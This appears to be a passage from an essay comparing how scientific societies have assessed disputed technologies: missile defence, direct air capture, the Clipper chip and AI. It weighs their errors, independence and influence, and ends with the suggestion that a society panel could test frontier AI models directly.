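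Neither critic showed that such a defence would work, and Levi acknowledged this because some of the study's assumptions were too favourable to the defence. The gain from firing early is also doubtful. A missile climbs almost straight up at first, so an early sighting reveals little about where it is going, and a National Academies panel concluded in 2012 that firing before the times the APS group had used would be counterproductive. But Levi was right that the step from "an interceptor could get there" to "not practical" was a judgement. Even a panel that makes no recommendations has to decide how much margin is enough. Kleppner and colleagues justified their judgement by citing the many optimistic assumptions behind their maps and the difficulties of command and control, which they had not calculated.

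North Korea's later missiles only partly matched the assumptions of Kleppner and colleagues, who had criticised earlier studies for assuming that an ICBM would burn for 300 seconds or more. The Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile that North Korea first tested in 2017, burns for an estimated 289 seconds, much closer to the earlier studies' figure than to the group's 240. North Korea's first solid-fuelled ICBM, the Hwasong-18, flew in April 2023, almost 20 years after the study. Analysts think it burns for about 170 seconds, as the group had assumed. The group was therefore right about the missile that mattered most, but expected it too soon. It also said it saw no way to deploy an effective boost-phase defence within ten years, and nobody has deployed one since.

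### Too late, or exactly on time?

Peter Zimmerman, who advised the Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Physics Today that the report was "rock-solid" but would have been more useful sooner. Before the November 2002 elections, his party controlled the Senate and would have held hearings. By July 2003, the 2004 budget was more or less settled, with over $600 million requested for boost-phase work, nearly all of it for the Airborne Laser. The society had first planned a smaller study that would have finished about a year earlier. It then added airborne and space-based weapons, and the group found that it had to do a lot of original research.

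Lamb thought the study had come out "at exactly the right time", according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study group questions effectiveness of proposed missile-defense system*. After the release, he and other members briefed congressional aides from both parties. He said Congress then froze the 2004 money for a new interceptor at $100 million, when the president had wanted to triple it. His figures are hard to reconcile with those in Physics Today, which put the request for interceptor research at about $60 million, and as a member of the study group he was not a neutral judge.

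The programme also continued after the freeze. In December 2003 the Missile Defense Agency chose Northrop Grumman to develop the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a fast rocket for boost-phase defence. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, after its cost had risen and its first flight had been delayed. The Airborne Laser programme ended soon afterwards, with the laser still far too weak. Lamb has suggested that the study drew sceptical attention to both kinds of system. That may be true, but these problems are enough to explain the cancellations, and six years is a long time for a report to take effect.

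### A survey with one new calculation

In about 54 pages, the 2022 study's 13 members, again led by Lamb, reviewed every proposed way to protect the United States from North Korean ICBMs. Thomas reported that they did little technical analysis of their own and relied mainly on public documents. These included yearly reports from the Pentagon's testing office and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.

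The Missile Defense Agency usually complains that outside studies lack secret data. Lamb answered that the 2012 National Academies panel had seen classified information and that his group had built on its report. His reply was reasonable, though it meant relying on classified information that was ten years old. Much of the open material came from officials with full access, so using public information did not cut his group off entirely from what was classified.

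In any case, the two sides' disagreement was not really about secrets. The only system that now defends the country against ICBMs has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Laura Grego, a co-chair, said it had hit its target in 10 of 19 tests since 1999. The agency told Breaking Defense that since 2017 it had fired three interceptors at two ICBM targets with countermeasures and hit both (*No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats*). Both accounts could be true. If each interceptor has a 10-in-19 chance of hitting and the defence fires four at each warhead, it has about a 95 percent chance of stopping one warhead, but only about a 60 percent chance of stopping every warhead in a salvo of ten. Even those odds assume the misses are independent, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

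James Wells, the other co-chair, said an effective system had to be able to assure people that millions would not die. The agency cited evidence from the Pentagon's testing office that the system could handle a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Even a panel with full access to classified information would have had to choose between those standards.

The study went wrong in its section on boost-phase defence, which did contain new calculations. The report had passed outside review, as well as review by the society's Panel on Public Affairs and its Council, but the society later admitted that it contained errors.

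### An interceptor slower than its label

Garwin and Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at MIT, proposed an "Airborne Patrol" in 2017 and 2018. Large drones carrying fast interceptors would circle over the sea near North Korea and fire them when satellites detected a launch. The 2022 panel judged that no boost-phase system, whether on land, at sea, in the air or in space, could defend the entire continental United States.

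The panel presented its map as showing where an interceptor with a speed of 5 kilometres per second would have to wait. According to Garwin (2022), in *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, the map's results came from interceptors that could not reach 4 kilometres per second. He did not know whether the panel had done this "by intent or inadvertence". On 27 May 2022, he and Postol showed the difference to congressional staff and at least one member of Congress.

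A kilometre per second matters a great deal here. To protect both Alaska and the East Coast, the defence has to hit the Hwasong-15 within 260 seconds of launch. Subtract the 65 seconds before it can fire, and the interceptor has 195 seconds to get there. With 50 seconds of steady acceleration, it covers

at 5 km/s: 5 × (195 − 25) = 850 km

at 4 km/s: 4 × (195 − 25) = 680 km

The slower interceptor has to start about 170 kilometres closer, but the drones have to stay 100 to 200 kilometres from the coast to be safe from North Korean air defences. The usable strip of sea is so narrow that losing 170 kilometres eliminates it.

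The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) defines burnout speed as an interceptor's actual speed when its engine stops, after gravity and air resistance have slowed it. For an interceptor that reaches 5 kilometres per second, the ideal speed, which ignores both effects, is 5.56. Confusing the two would therefore cause an error of only about half a kilometre per second, too little on its own to explain the gap that Garwin described.

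### Three years to a corrected edition

In September 2022, seven months after the study's release, The New York Times reported that the society had admitted to understating how well a new plan for shooting down missiles might work (*Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense*, 2022). The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for such systems, posted the story on its website. In November the society's board called for realistic tests and "regular independent technical review" in its statement *Missile Defense Systems* (2022).

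The corrected edition came out in February 2025, three years after the original. By then, four panel members had published the new calculations in a journal. The society also released the full specifications of the modeled rockets so that outsiders could rerun the calculations.

The main change is that the American Physical Society now accepts that 5-kilometre-per-second interceptors fired from drones could reach a Hwasong-15 in time to protect the whole continental United States. The drones would have to fire at the first possible moment, and North Korea's air defences would have to reach no more than about 100 kilometres out to sea. If those defences reach 200 kilometres, hardly any safe area is left. Interceptors travelling at 4 kilometres per second could still protect the Midwest and the West Coast.

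The answer is still no for the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. An interceptor would have only 100 seconds of flight, and no safe launch site would let it protect the Northeast. The panel based its model of this missile partly on the 2003 study's model, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent evidence. The conclusions about the system in Alaska and California and about the number of interceptors needed in orbit did not change.

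In October 2022 Garwin argued that North Korea had still not tested a solid-fuelled ICBM, 19 years after the first study warned of one. North Korea tested one, the Hwasong-18, six months later. The error therefore did the most harm at the start. In February 2022 an accurate report would have told Congress that the drones might be able to reach the ICBMs North Korea had tested by then. By the time the society reported this, the finding applied to only part of the country's arsenal.

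The correction also settles less than it seems to, because it concerns reaching the missile, and the interceptor then has to hit it. The last stage, called the kill vehicle, finds the missile beside its own bright exhaust and steers into it. The panel's 5-kilometre-per-second interceptor carries a kill vehicle of only 35 kilograms, and the panel did not check whether one so light could do the job. In 2003 the study group had calculated that a capable one would weigh 136. The speed that each stage of a rocket adds is

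gain = 9.81 × I × ln(mass before burning ÷ mass after)

where I measures how efficiently the stage uses its fuel. With the society's figures, the two stages add about 2.6 and 3.0 kilometres per second when the kill vehicle weighs 35 kilograms, but only 2.0 and 1.4 when it weighs 136. The total falls from about 5.6 to 3.4, before gravity and air resistance. Newer parts are lighter than those of 2003, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. Garwin himself conceded that the final collision needed more attention than he and Postol had been able to give it.

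### Did the members' politics cause the mistake?

Breaking Defense noted in 2022 that the panel included several scientists known for supporting nuclear arms control. Grego was on leave from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Philip Coyle worked for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Lamb, Grego and Frank von Hippel were among the leaders of the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which the APS had supported. People who want fewer nuclear weapons often oppose missile defence because they expect rivals to build more missiles in response, and the error favoured their side.

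There is a fair amount of evidence on the other side. The panel also had members from Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American Physical Society's (2025) biographies list Lamb's work as a consultant to the Defense Department. The people who caught the mistake did not support missile defence either. In 2000 Garwin and Postol had helped write a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT on how easily decoys could defeat the midcourse system. One of their co-authors, Steve Fetter, sat on the APS panel.

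Attachment to an earlier conclusion may have mattered more than attitudes to arms control. Lamb had led the committee that recommended the 2003 study, co-chaired that study, and then proposed and chaired the next one. Two other members, David Barton and William Priedhorsky, had also served on both studies. Coyle had praised the first study at the time, contrasting it with the "spin" of political Washington. When a new calculation also counted against boost-phase defence, it matched what they already believed, and people check such results less carefully. Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan had made the same complaint about the laser panel in 1987, with weaker evidence.

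Garwin and Postol had a strong reason to check the calculations because they had their own design to defend. A society could use that motive by sending its calculations, before publication, to the people whose proposal it is judging. They would not need the right to change the conclusions. Nothing in the study was secret, so no official would have had to approve sharing the calculations with Garwin and Postol.

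### Reviewers who did see the secrets

In the revised edition, the American Physical Society panel discusses why independent reviews of missile defence so rarely have any effect. It writes that many programmes began with a president's enthusiasm or an urgent threat, and so skipped the usual checks, such as testing a weapon before buying it. The panel then lists reviews that the government itself had requested.

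In 1998 a panel under General Larry Welch found the US missile defence programme in a "rush to failure". In 2010 Congress ordered a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on secret work. JASON wanted the Missile Defense Agency to give outside laboratories and academics full knowledge of its programmes, so that they could criticise them and take the attacker's role. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary of the study. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned about the difficulty of telling warheads from decoys. The Arms Control Association, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found it remarkable that the Pentagon's own scientists had to explain to the agency how far it had strayed from basic physics.

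The 2012 National Academies panel was blunter than any APS study. It recommended that the Pentagon spend no more money on boost-phase defence and redesign the midcourse system with new interceptors and radars. The Pentagon apparently decided it could not start again, and made smaller improvements. That panel was also criticised, despite its access. According to SpaceNews, Postol and another physicist, George Lewis, called its report "an astonishing document" full of flawed assumptions and inconsistencies.

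Lamb's group chose these examples, and a supporter of missile defence might choose others. But officials have also set aside advice from panels that had clearances, which suggests that the lack of clearances is a poor explanation for why officials ignore APS studies.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a few weeks before the corrected edition appeared, President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome. Earlier policy was to defend against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The new order also covered attacks by Russia and China, and called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in their boost phase.

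The panel had therefore just estimated, for North Korea alone, one of the things the president now wanted on a larger scale. The table gives its estimates of the number of interceptors in orbit, which do not cover the defence of Alaska and some northern cities.

| Attack from North Korea | Firing at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
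| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Launches have become far cheaper since 2003, when the first study group warned that a space-based defence would need five to ten times the country's launch capacity. Cheaper launches make each interceptor more affordable, but they don't bring the satellites within range any sooner, so the defence would still need a large number of them.

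Opponents of Golden Dome soon cited the report. In *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk at an APS meeting, Grego (2026) quoted its verdict that the existing midcourse system could stop only the simplest attacks. She argued that using such systems against Russia and China would be costly and ineffective and would encourage an arms race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the same finding, but Grego co-chaired the panel and is a research director at the Union, so this citation is little evidence that the report has persuaded anyone else. Her inference about midcourse defence is still sound, because a system that struggles with ten North Korean missiles will do worse against hundreds of better ones.

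Supporters of Golden Dome mostly make a different case. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a discussion at a Washington research institute, Tom Karako said that the initiative was meant to supplement deterrence, not replace it, and that every weapon is limited. He and the other speakers talked as much about drones and cruise missiles as about ICBMs. Daniel Karbler, a retired general, wanted protection against a single shot that an enemy might fire to test American resolve. The APS panel explicitly left out the value of a partial defence and did not study drones or cruise missiles, so its findings don't address much of this. But they do count against Karbler's hope that Golden Dome would give leaders more time to decide, because interceptors in orbit would leave less time for whoever had to fire them unless the country had many more.

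There is no sign that the report has changed the policy. The Biden administration's 2022 missile defence review left out boost-phase weapons, but by then the APS had admitted the errors in its study, and the National Academies had given the same advice ten years earlier. Since 2025, policy has moved the other way. By February 2026, Congress had set aside about $25 billion for Golden Dome. Karako said that "vanishingly little" of it had gone into contracts, and he attributed the delay to the months it took to confirm a general to run the programme and draw up a plan.

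## What happened when a panel judged private companies' claims?

Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI and have no obligation to share it with a scientific society, whereas governments held most of the evidence in the reactor and missile-defence disputes. The closest APS precedent is its 2011 assessment of direct air capture, the use of machines to take carbon dioxide out of ordinary air. Several start-ups were developing such machines, but nobody had yet built even a pilot plant. Two of the developers, David Keith and Klaus Lackner, had published cost estimates of $140 and $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide for systems that could be built at the time. The APS panel estimated $600 or more.

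### A panel that avoided secrets

*Direct Air Capture of CO2 with Chemicals* (Socolow, Desmond and colleagues, 2011) reports a two-year study by a panel of 13 members from universities, government laboratories and industry. None listed an air-capture company as an employer. Robert Socolow of Princeton University co-chaired the study with Michael Desmond, who had worked for the oil company BP for 30 years. BP also helped to pay for Socolow's research programme. For part of the study, Socolow chaired the Panel on Public Affairs, which oversaw the work. Another study member worked for Alstom, which built equipment for power stations.

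The APS shared the cost with the Department of Energy, the National Commission on Energy Policy, the Dreyfus Foundation and Gerry Lenfest, a philanthropist. According to the report, none of these sponsors reviewed the text. Two earlier co-chairs had left the panel for senior jobs at the Department of Energy and took no further part in the study.

Keith, Lackner and a third developer, Peter Eisenberger, gave the panel many hours of their time. All three were physicists who thought the idea needed independent evaluation. But the panel "sought to avoid learning any of their ideas that could not be made public". The laser group of 1987 chose to learn such ideas, and officials then held its report for seven months. No company could hold up the air-capture panel's report that way, but the panel could not examine the designs that the companies hoped to sell.

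Desmond later complained that his group had struggled to get enough data from the companies, and said that claims of low cost were almost impossible to verify without it, according to press coverage quoted in *APS on Chemical Air Capture of Carbon* (Pielke, 2011). He added that the companies' numbers "don't seem credible". The panel had much better grounds for calling the claims unverified than for calling them wrong.

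All three developers were among the 21 people who reviewed a late draft of the panel's report, so the APS had already tried the kind of check that might have caught the error in its 2022 missile-defence study.

### How the panel reached $600

The panel could not estimate the cost of the companies' machines, so it estimated the cost of one it could describe in public, which it called a benchmark. The design came from a 2006 paper by Renato Baciocchi and colleagues, including panel member Marco Mazzotti.

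Only one in 2,500 molecules in the air is carbon dioxide, so the plant has to move a huge amount of air. Fans blow it through about 330 squat towers, where a solution of sodium hydroxide absorbs half the carbon dioxide. Adding calcium hydroxide turns the captured carbon into solid calcium carbonate. A kiln heats this to 900°C to release the carbon dioxide, and the plant recycles both chemicals. Paper mills use similar chemistry, but nobody had demonstrated the oxygen-fired kiln that the panel assumed.

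The benchmark would capture a million tonnes a year. The main equipment would cost about $480 million, including $290 million for the towers. The panel then multiplied by 4.5, using a rule of thumb from the chemical industry. A factor of 2.7 covers pipes, instruments and installation, another third covers buildings and roads, and a further quarter covers surprises:

2.7 × 1.33 × 1.25 ≈ 4.5

That makes $2.2 billion. Each year the owner has to recover 5 percent of this for depreciation and 7 percent as a return on the investment.

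| Cost | How the panel got it | Per tonne captured |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12% a year of $2.2 billion | $260 |
| Maintenance, labour, chemicals and water | Mostly a fixed share of the capital cost | $90 |
| Electricity | 0.49 megawatt-hours at $71 each | $35 |
| Natural gas | 7.7 million BTU at $6 per million | $46 |
| Total | | About $430 |

The headline figure is higher because the plant's electricity also causes emissions. With average American electricity, power stations would emit about 0.3 tonnes for every tonne the plant captured, leaving a net gain of 0.7 tonnes:

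$430 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $610

The result depends heavily on how hard the fans have to work. If the air met about seven times as much resistance, power stations would emit nine tonnes for every ten captured, and the same formula would give over $4,000.

Energy makes up less than a fifth of the $430 estimate. Capital costs, and the maintenance and labour costs that the panel calculated from them, make up about four-fifths. The estimate therefore depended mostly on the price of the equipment, above all the towers.

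The panel called this its optimistic case. With a multiplier of 6, which the panel thought more appropriate for a first plant, the cost rose to $780. The panel warned that such estimates are accurate to within 50 percent at best, and that real plants usually cost more than expected. It did not include the cost of storing the carbon dioxide.

To check its method, the panel applied the same rules to a system that captures carbon dioxide from a coal plant's chimney. The panel estimated a cost of $62 per tonne captured, compared with an inflation-adjusted $61 in a detailed government study. But the panel had taken its equipment prices from that study, so the comparison tested only the multiplier and the financial rules.

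After allowing for emissions, the chimney system cost about $80 per tonne, roughly an eighth as much as air capture. Socolow said that "the ratio is more important than the numbers", according to APS News' *Assessment Casts Doubt on Utility of Direct Air Capture of CO2* (2011). Using the same rules for both systems cancels some errors, but it does not help if one of the designs is a poor choice.

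### "Outdated technology"

The developers objected to the panel's analysis. In his reply, the opening of which appears in *David Keith on the APS Report* (2011), Keith praised the panel's physics and chemistry and admitted his own bias and self-interest, but disputed the cost. Lackner said he "would have given up long ago" if he had believed the cost was $600 a tonne. He said the panel had analysed only outdated technology, whereas his own machine used a plastic that absorbs carbon dioxide when dry and releases it when wet.

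In *Yes, We Can Afford to Remove Carbon from Air* (2011), published by Columbia University's Earth Institute, Lackner and Sarah Brennan argued more broadly that new technologies often become ten or twenty times cheaper, and that the panel's method would have ruled out solar power too. They disclosed that one of them was involved with an air-capture company. The panel did not estimate how much costs might fall with experience, but solar power is a success story, and many new technologies never become cheap. Lackner and Brennan also wrongly said that the report expected air capture to be too expensive for ever.

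Socolow and colleagues had said that their figures did not show how much a completely different design could save. They had identified a more open tower, like a cooling tower, as the most promising change. The towers were the largest uncertainty, and a more open one would be much cheaper if it worked. But their first key message was that air capture "is not currently an economically viable approach" to climate change, a claim that covered every design. It was reasonable in 2011 only because no company had publicly shown that it could do better.

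Socolow, Desmond, Mazzotti and a fourth author defended their enclosed towers in 2013, arguing that an open structure could release tonnes of caustic mist a day and that some places might not permit it. Keith's company, Carbon Engineering, later measured the air leaving its pilot plant. Each cubic metre contained less than 0.6 milligrams of potassium hydroxide, the caustic chemical the company uses, compared with a recommended workplace limit of 2 milligrams. The company concluded that the worry was mistaken. But a full-size plant would move about 5 billion cubic metres of air a day, which at 0.6 milligrams per cubic metre would carry about three tonnes of the chemical daily. The APS authors could therefore still be right about the total, even though the air might be safe to breathe.

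### Carbon Engineering publishes its design

*A Process for Capturing CO2 from the Atmosphere* (Keith, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) described the company's plant in detail and put the cost of capture at $94 to $232 per tonne of CO2. According to Harvard's engineering school, this was the first time anyone had published the costs of a commercial air-capture process.

The $94 figure is per tonne captured, while the $600 figure allows for emissions from electricity, so the two aren't directly comparable. Using the panel's financial assumptions and gas price, Carbon Engineering's range becomes $107 to $249 per tonne captured, compared with the panel's $430 to $550.

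Keith and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap to differences in design. When they estimated the cost of the APS benchmark design themselves, they got roughly the panel's figures. Their own plant used cooling-tower parts and plastic packing (the material that spreads the liquid out to meet the air). This packing cost less than $250 per cubic metre, while the panel had assumed steel packing at $1,700.

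The effect of this one change is easy to estimate. The panel's towers cost about $1,300 for each tonne of yearly capacity, and Carbon Engineering's equivalent cost $285. Capital charges, maintenance and labour come to about 16 percent a year on the panel's assumptions:

APS towers: $1,300 × 0.16 ≈ $210 per tonne

Carbon Engineering: $285 × 0.16 ≈ $45 per tonne

Replacing the towers would therefore cut the panel's estimate from $430 to about $265, close to the top of the company's range. The panel's arithmetic was sound, and it had said where the savings might be. But a later National Academies review found that the benchmark had "key limitations", because the panel had adapted equipment for chimney gas to a much more dilute source.

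The company's figures were also only estimates, and all the authors were employees with a financial stake. They had quotes from suppliers, a cost estimate from an outside engineering firm and data from a pilot plant, but the pilot captured only about 0.6 tonnes a day, roughly 1/4,500 as much as the proposed plant would. They acknowledged that their 20 percent allowance for surprises was too low for a first plant.

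### What has it cost since?

Real plants have so far been expensive. In 2023, Occidental, the oil company that bought Carbon Engineering that year, said its first large plant, Stratos in Texas, would cost about $1.3 billion. Stratos is designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year, which works out to about $2,600 per tonne of yearly capacity. The APS benchmark was $2,200 in 2009 prices. After inflation, Stratos is perhaps a fifth cheaper than the benchmark, a much smaller saving than Carbon Engineering's 2018 study would suggest. However, Stratos is a first plant and half the size of the one in the study.

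Measured running costs are scarce because companies keep them private. Climeworks, a Swiss company that opened a plant in Iceland in 2024, has not released its costs. *Carbon Capture Costs Needs Reassessment, Engineers Say*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, cites reports of about $1,000 a tonne and a company target of $400 to $600. Climeworks uses solid filters, so its costs are not a test of the APS design, but they fit Desmond's warning that costs nearly always rise when engineers put a whole system together. The panel's figure has been a better guide to the costs of early plants than the developers' estimates, but it is too soon to say what later plants will cost.

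### Did the report change anything?

The report did not stop investment. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, start-ups had attracted millions of dollars in venture capital before it came out. Carbon Engineering (2017) listed Bill Gates among its investors in slides for a project with the Department of Energy, one of the study's sponsors. CleanTechnica, a critical trade publication, later reported that three fossil-fuel firms had invested $68 million in the company. Some investors may have stayed away because of the report, but there would be no record of their decisions.

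The report influenced the argument over air capture. Physics Today's *Can carbon capture from air shift the climate change equation* called it "influential" and repeated its $600 estimate. Keith told Biofuels Digest in 2018 that the report had "essentially dismissed the idea". His company's paper said people disputed air capture partly because nobody had published enough detail for outsiders to check the cost. The APS estimate probably gave the company a reason to publish that detail, which may be the report's most useful effect.

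The panel's effect on policy is less evident. It made no recommendations, but it advised against relying on air capture while large power stations were still emitting carbon dioxide. The United States now subsidises air capture anyway, at $180 a tonne, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics (2026), which opposes the technology. The APS returned to the subject in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2025).

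### What a benchmark can test

The panel showed that one particular design could not capture carbon dioxide cheaply, which did not disprove the companies' claim that some design could. A benchmark built by outsiders can still help test whether a claim about a secret design is plausible, because it shows how that design would have to differ. Anyone who promised $200 a tonne in 2011 needed far cheaper towers or a different process, and an investor could ask which it was.

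Only a limit that applies to every design could refute the claim outright. The panel calculated one such limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to separate and compress a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is about 0.18 megawatt-hours, or $13 at the electricity price the panel used. This minimum cost is far too low to rule out anything the companies had promised.

Unlike the air-capture machines of 2011, most frontier models are available to anyone who pays, so a panel on AI could often test the product itself. Paid access may not be enough for every question, and the panel would still need something like a benchmark for unreleased models.

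Testing the product does not entirely remove the problem, because a company whose model fails a test can blame the panel's elicitation, much as Lackner blamed the APS panel's choice of technology. The company can't use that excuse if it says its model lacks a dangerous ability and the panel gets the model to show it.

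## What have computing societies and academies said about AI so far?

Physicists would probably not lead a study of AI. More likely hosts are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the oldest society for computer scientists; the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose members do AI research; the engineers' society IEEE; and the national academies. All of them have published on AI, but they have mostly reviewed the literature, held discussions or polled their members, and have hardly ever tested a model.

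### An encryption panel with no verdict

ACM's first big policy study, like several of the APS's, began with a disputed government technology. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key so that police with legal authorisation could unlock a suspect's calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the system and classified its algorithm. Within days, Barbara Simons, who chaired ACM's US policy committee (USACM), had the idea of a panel.

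The ten members came from both sides of the dispute. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) lists among them the NSA official who organised the agency's technical support for the scheme, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography and a lawyer from a privacy group. The National Science Foundation paid part of the cost. It expected a report in six months, according to the grants database Grantome, but ACM (1994) described a ten-month review.

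The panel was less independent than its balance suggests. In 1993 the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine the secret algorithm. Two of them, Dorothy Denning and Stephen Kent, then joined the ACM panel, which Kent chaired. The panel's author notes mention Denning's work on the examination but not Kent's. The draft's reviewers came from USACM and a second ACM committee, whose chair was also on the panel.

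Landau and colleagues used only unclassified sources. They explained how encryption works, set out the views of the police, the intelligence agencies and privacy advocates, and ended with a list of questions. They reached no conclusion about Clipper, which is unsurprising given who the members were. The members did not have to answer one another point by point, a procedure Barry Casper had proposed for the APS in 1974.

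One researcher, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, learned more about whether Clipper worked by testing a prototype. He found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data that police needed to identify the right key. A user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that the government could not unlock. Newspapers reported this in early June 1994, four weeks before the panel's report came out.

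On 30 June, the day the report was released, USACM (1994) urged the White House to withdraw Clipper. ACM separated study from opinion more than the APS had in 1987, since the panel had made no finding that the committee could overstate. But USACM had convened the panel, and its Washington office emailed the two press releases less than two minutes apart. Clipper was never widely adopted. A later and much longer study, requested by Congress, called for looser export controls on encryption, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, and the government loosened them a few years afterwards. It's hard to say how much the ACM panel contributed.

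### The sceptics of 2009

AAAI's first panel on the long-term future of AI was asked to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", according to AAAI, wording that leaned towards treating the anxieties as unfounded. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then the society's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. After months of emails and calls, the participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated genetic engineering in 1975.

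In their interim report, the chairs of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and one subgroup suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs noted that researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

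Some of the panel's advice was more cautious. The panel wanted research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. The panel also warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day build malware that used AI to learn about its victims.

The panel's research advice has held up better than its reassurance. Nobody has lost control of AI on the scale the panel had in mind, so its forecast has not failed. But by 2026 Anthropic was assessing its models for both automated AI research and catastrophic misalignment. Selman had changed his mind much sooner. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk about five years after the panel, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and reported that many AI researchers now felt differently, mainly because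 machine perception had begun to work.

The panel had no test results to support its scepticism, and its interim report did not specify what evidence would change its mind. But according to Horvitz (2014), the panel led to a standing programme of studies, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

### Seventeen chapters and a survey

Horvitz, Selman and five other participants from 2009 also joined AAAI's next big panel. Francesca Rossi of IBM, the society's president, chose 24 researchers to work with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They held monthly calls and one full-day meeting. Their report (AAAI, 2025) has 17 short chapters on subjects from reasoning to geopolitics and consists mostly of experts' accounts of their own fields.

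The society also invited its whole community to answer a survey and got 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two-thirds of the respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a corporate research group. Just over half were in North America. AAAI's introduction does not give the number of people invited, so readers cannot work out the response rate.

In one widely reported result, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system as capable as people across most mental tasks. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as the view of 76 percent of all 475 researchers, and as a view about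 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Both parts of that are doubtful, because the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent those on public perceptions of AI and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter are exact fractions of 160, so about 160 people probably answered that theme. If the AGI theme drew a similar share to these, the 76 percent figure is based on the answers of roughly 110 to 200 people who chose to give an opinion on AGI.

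The forecast's wording makes it hard to judge, even now. By early 2025, companies were already training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Since then they have done much more of this, and have given models tools and groups of other models to work with. Respondents might disagree about whether that is scaling or a new approach, and AGI has no agreed definition.

The answers on reasoning allow a better comparison. Nearly 62 percent of respondents thought that symbolic techniques, which follow explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The Anthropic model that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 is a neural network, which counts against that estimate. But the formalisation relied on a proof checker, a symbolic program, and AAAI's reasoning chapter had recommended this sort of combination.

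The chapter's three chairs specialised in constraint solving, automated reasoning and planning, fields with a long symbolic tradition. They worried that too few respondents valued formal methods and suggested communicating the methods' success better. They may be right, but they had a professional stake in the answer, like the doctors on medical panels who favoured their own treatments. On this panel, loyalty to a method seems at least as likely to cause bias as loyalty to a company.

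### A request for fact-checking

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter closest to the subject of society studies. The chapter reports a survey in which 78 percent of respondents, about 133 of the roughly 171 people who answered questions on this theme, wanted a community initiative to fact-check claims about AI. It also warns that the respondents were self-selected.

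In the same results, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. Brooks took this to mean that people overrate AI. Most respondents probably did mean that, since a later question about hype got similar support, but someone who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed. The chapter also puts support for a register of predictions at 59 percent, but the 40 percent who agreed and the 29 percent who strongly agreed add up to 69. These are small faults, but an APS review committee would have had a fair chance of catching them.

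Respondents also wanted recorded public debates, and AAAI has started something similar. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced a series of video discussions among the report's contributors, beginning with AGI. AAAI does not appear to have set up a fact-checking service, which would need money, staff and access to models.

### The National Academies and AI-designed viruses

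The US National Academies came closer to a society study with *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for an assessment of how AI might affect biological risks, and the Defense Department paid for it with help from the National Academy of Sciences. The department also advised on the scope, as sponsors of APS studies may. The study committee had 12 members from universities, companies and government laboratories. Nine outside experts reviewed the draft, and two more oversaw the review.

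The charge covered AI tools that learn from biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The committee considered general chatbots only as possible assistants for using those tools. It read the literature, held three public meetings between August and October 2024, and commissioned a background paper from Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who builds AI models of genomes. It saw no classified information, and the National Academies warned readers that the report was not a threat assessment.

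The committee asked how much AI adds to what people could already do, which is roughly the factor u in the formula for expected harm. It found that existing tools could design new single molecules, such as toxins, but that any harm would probably stay local. For making known pathogens more dangerous, it thought the tools might model a few specific features but lacked the data to do much more. Its firmest finding was that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and that nobody knew of a dataset that could train such a tool. Someone would also still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

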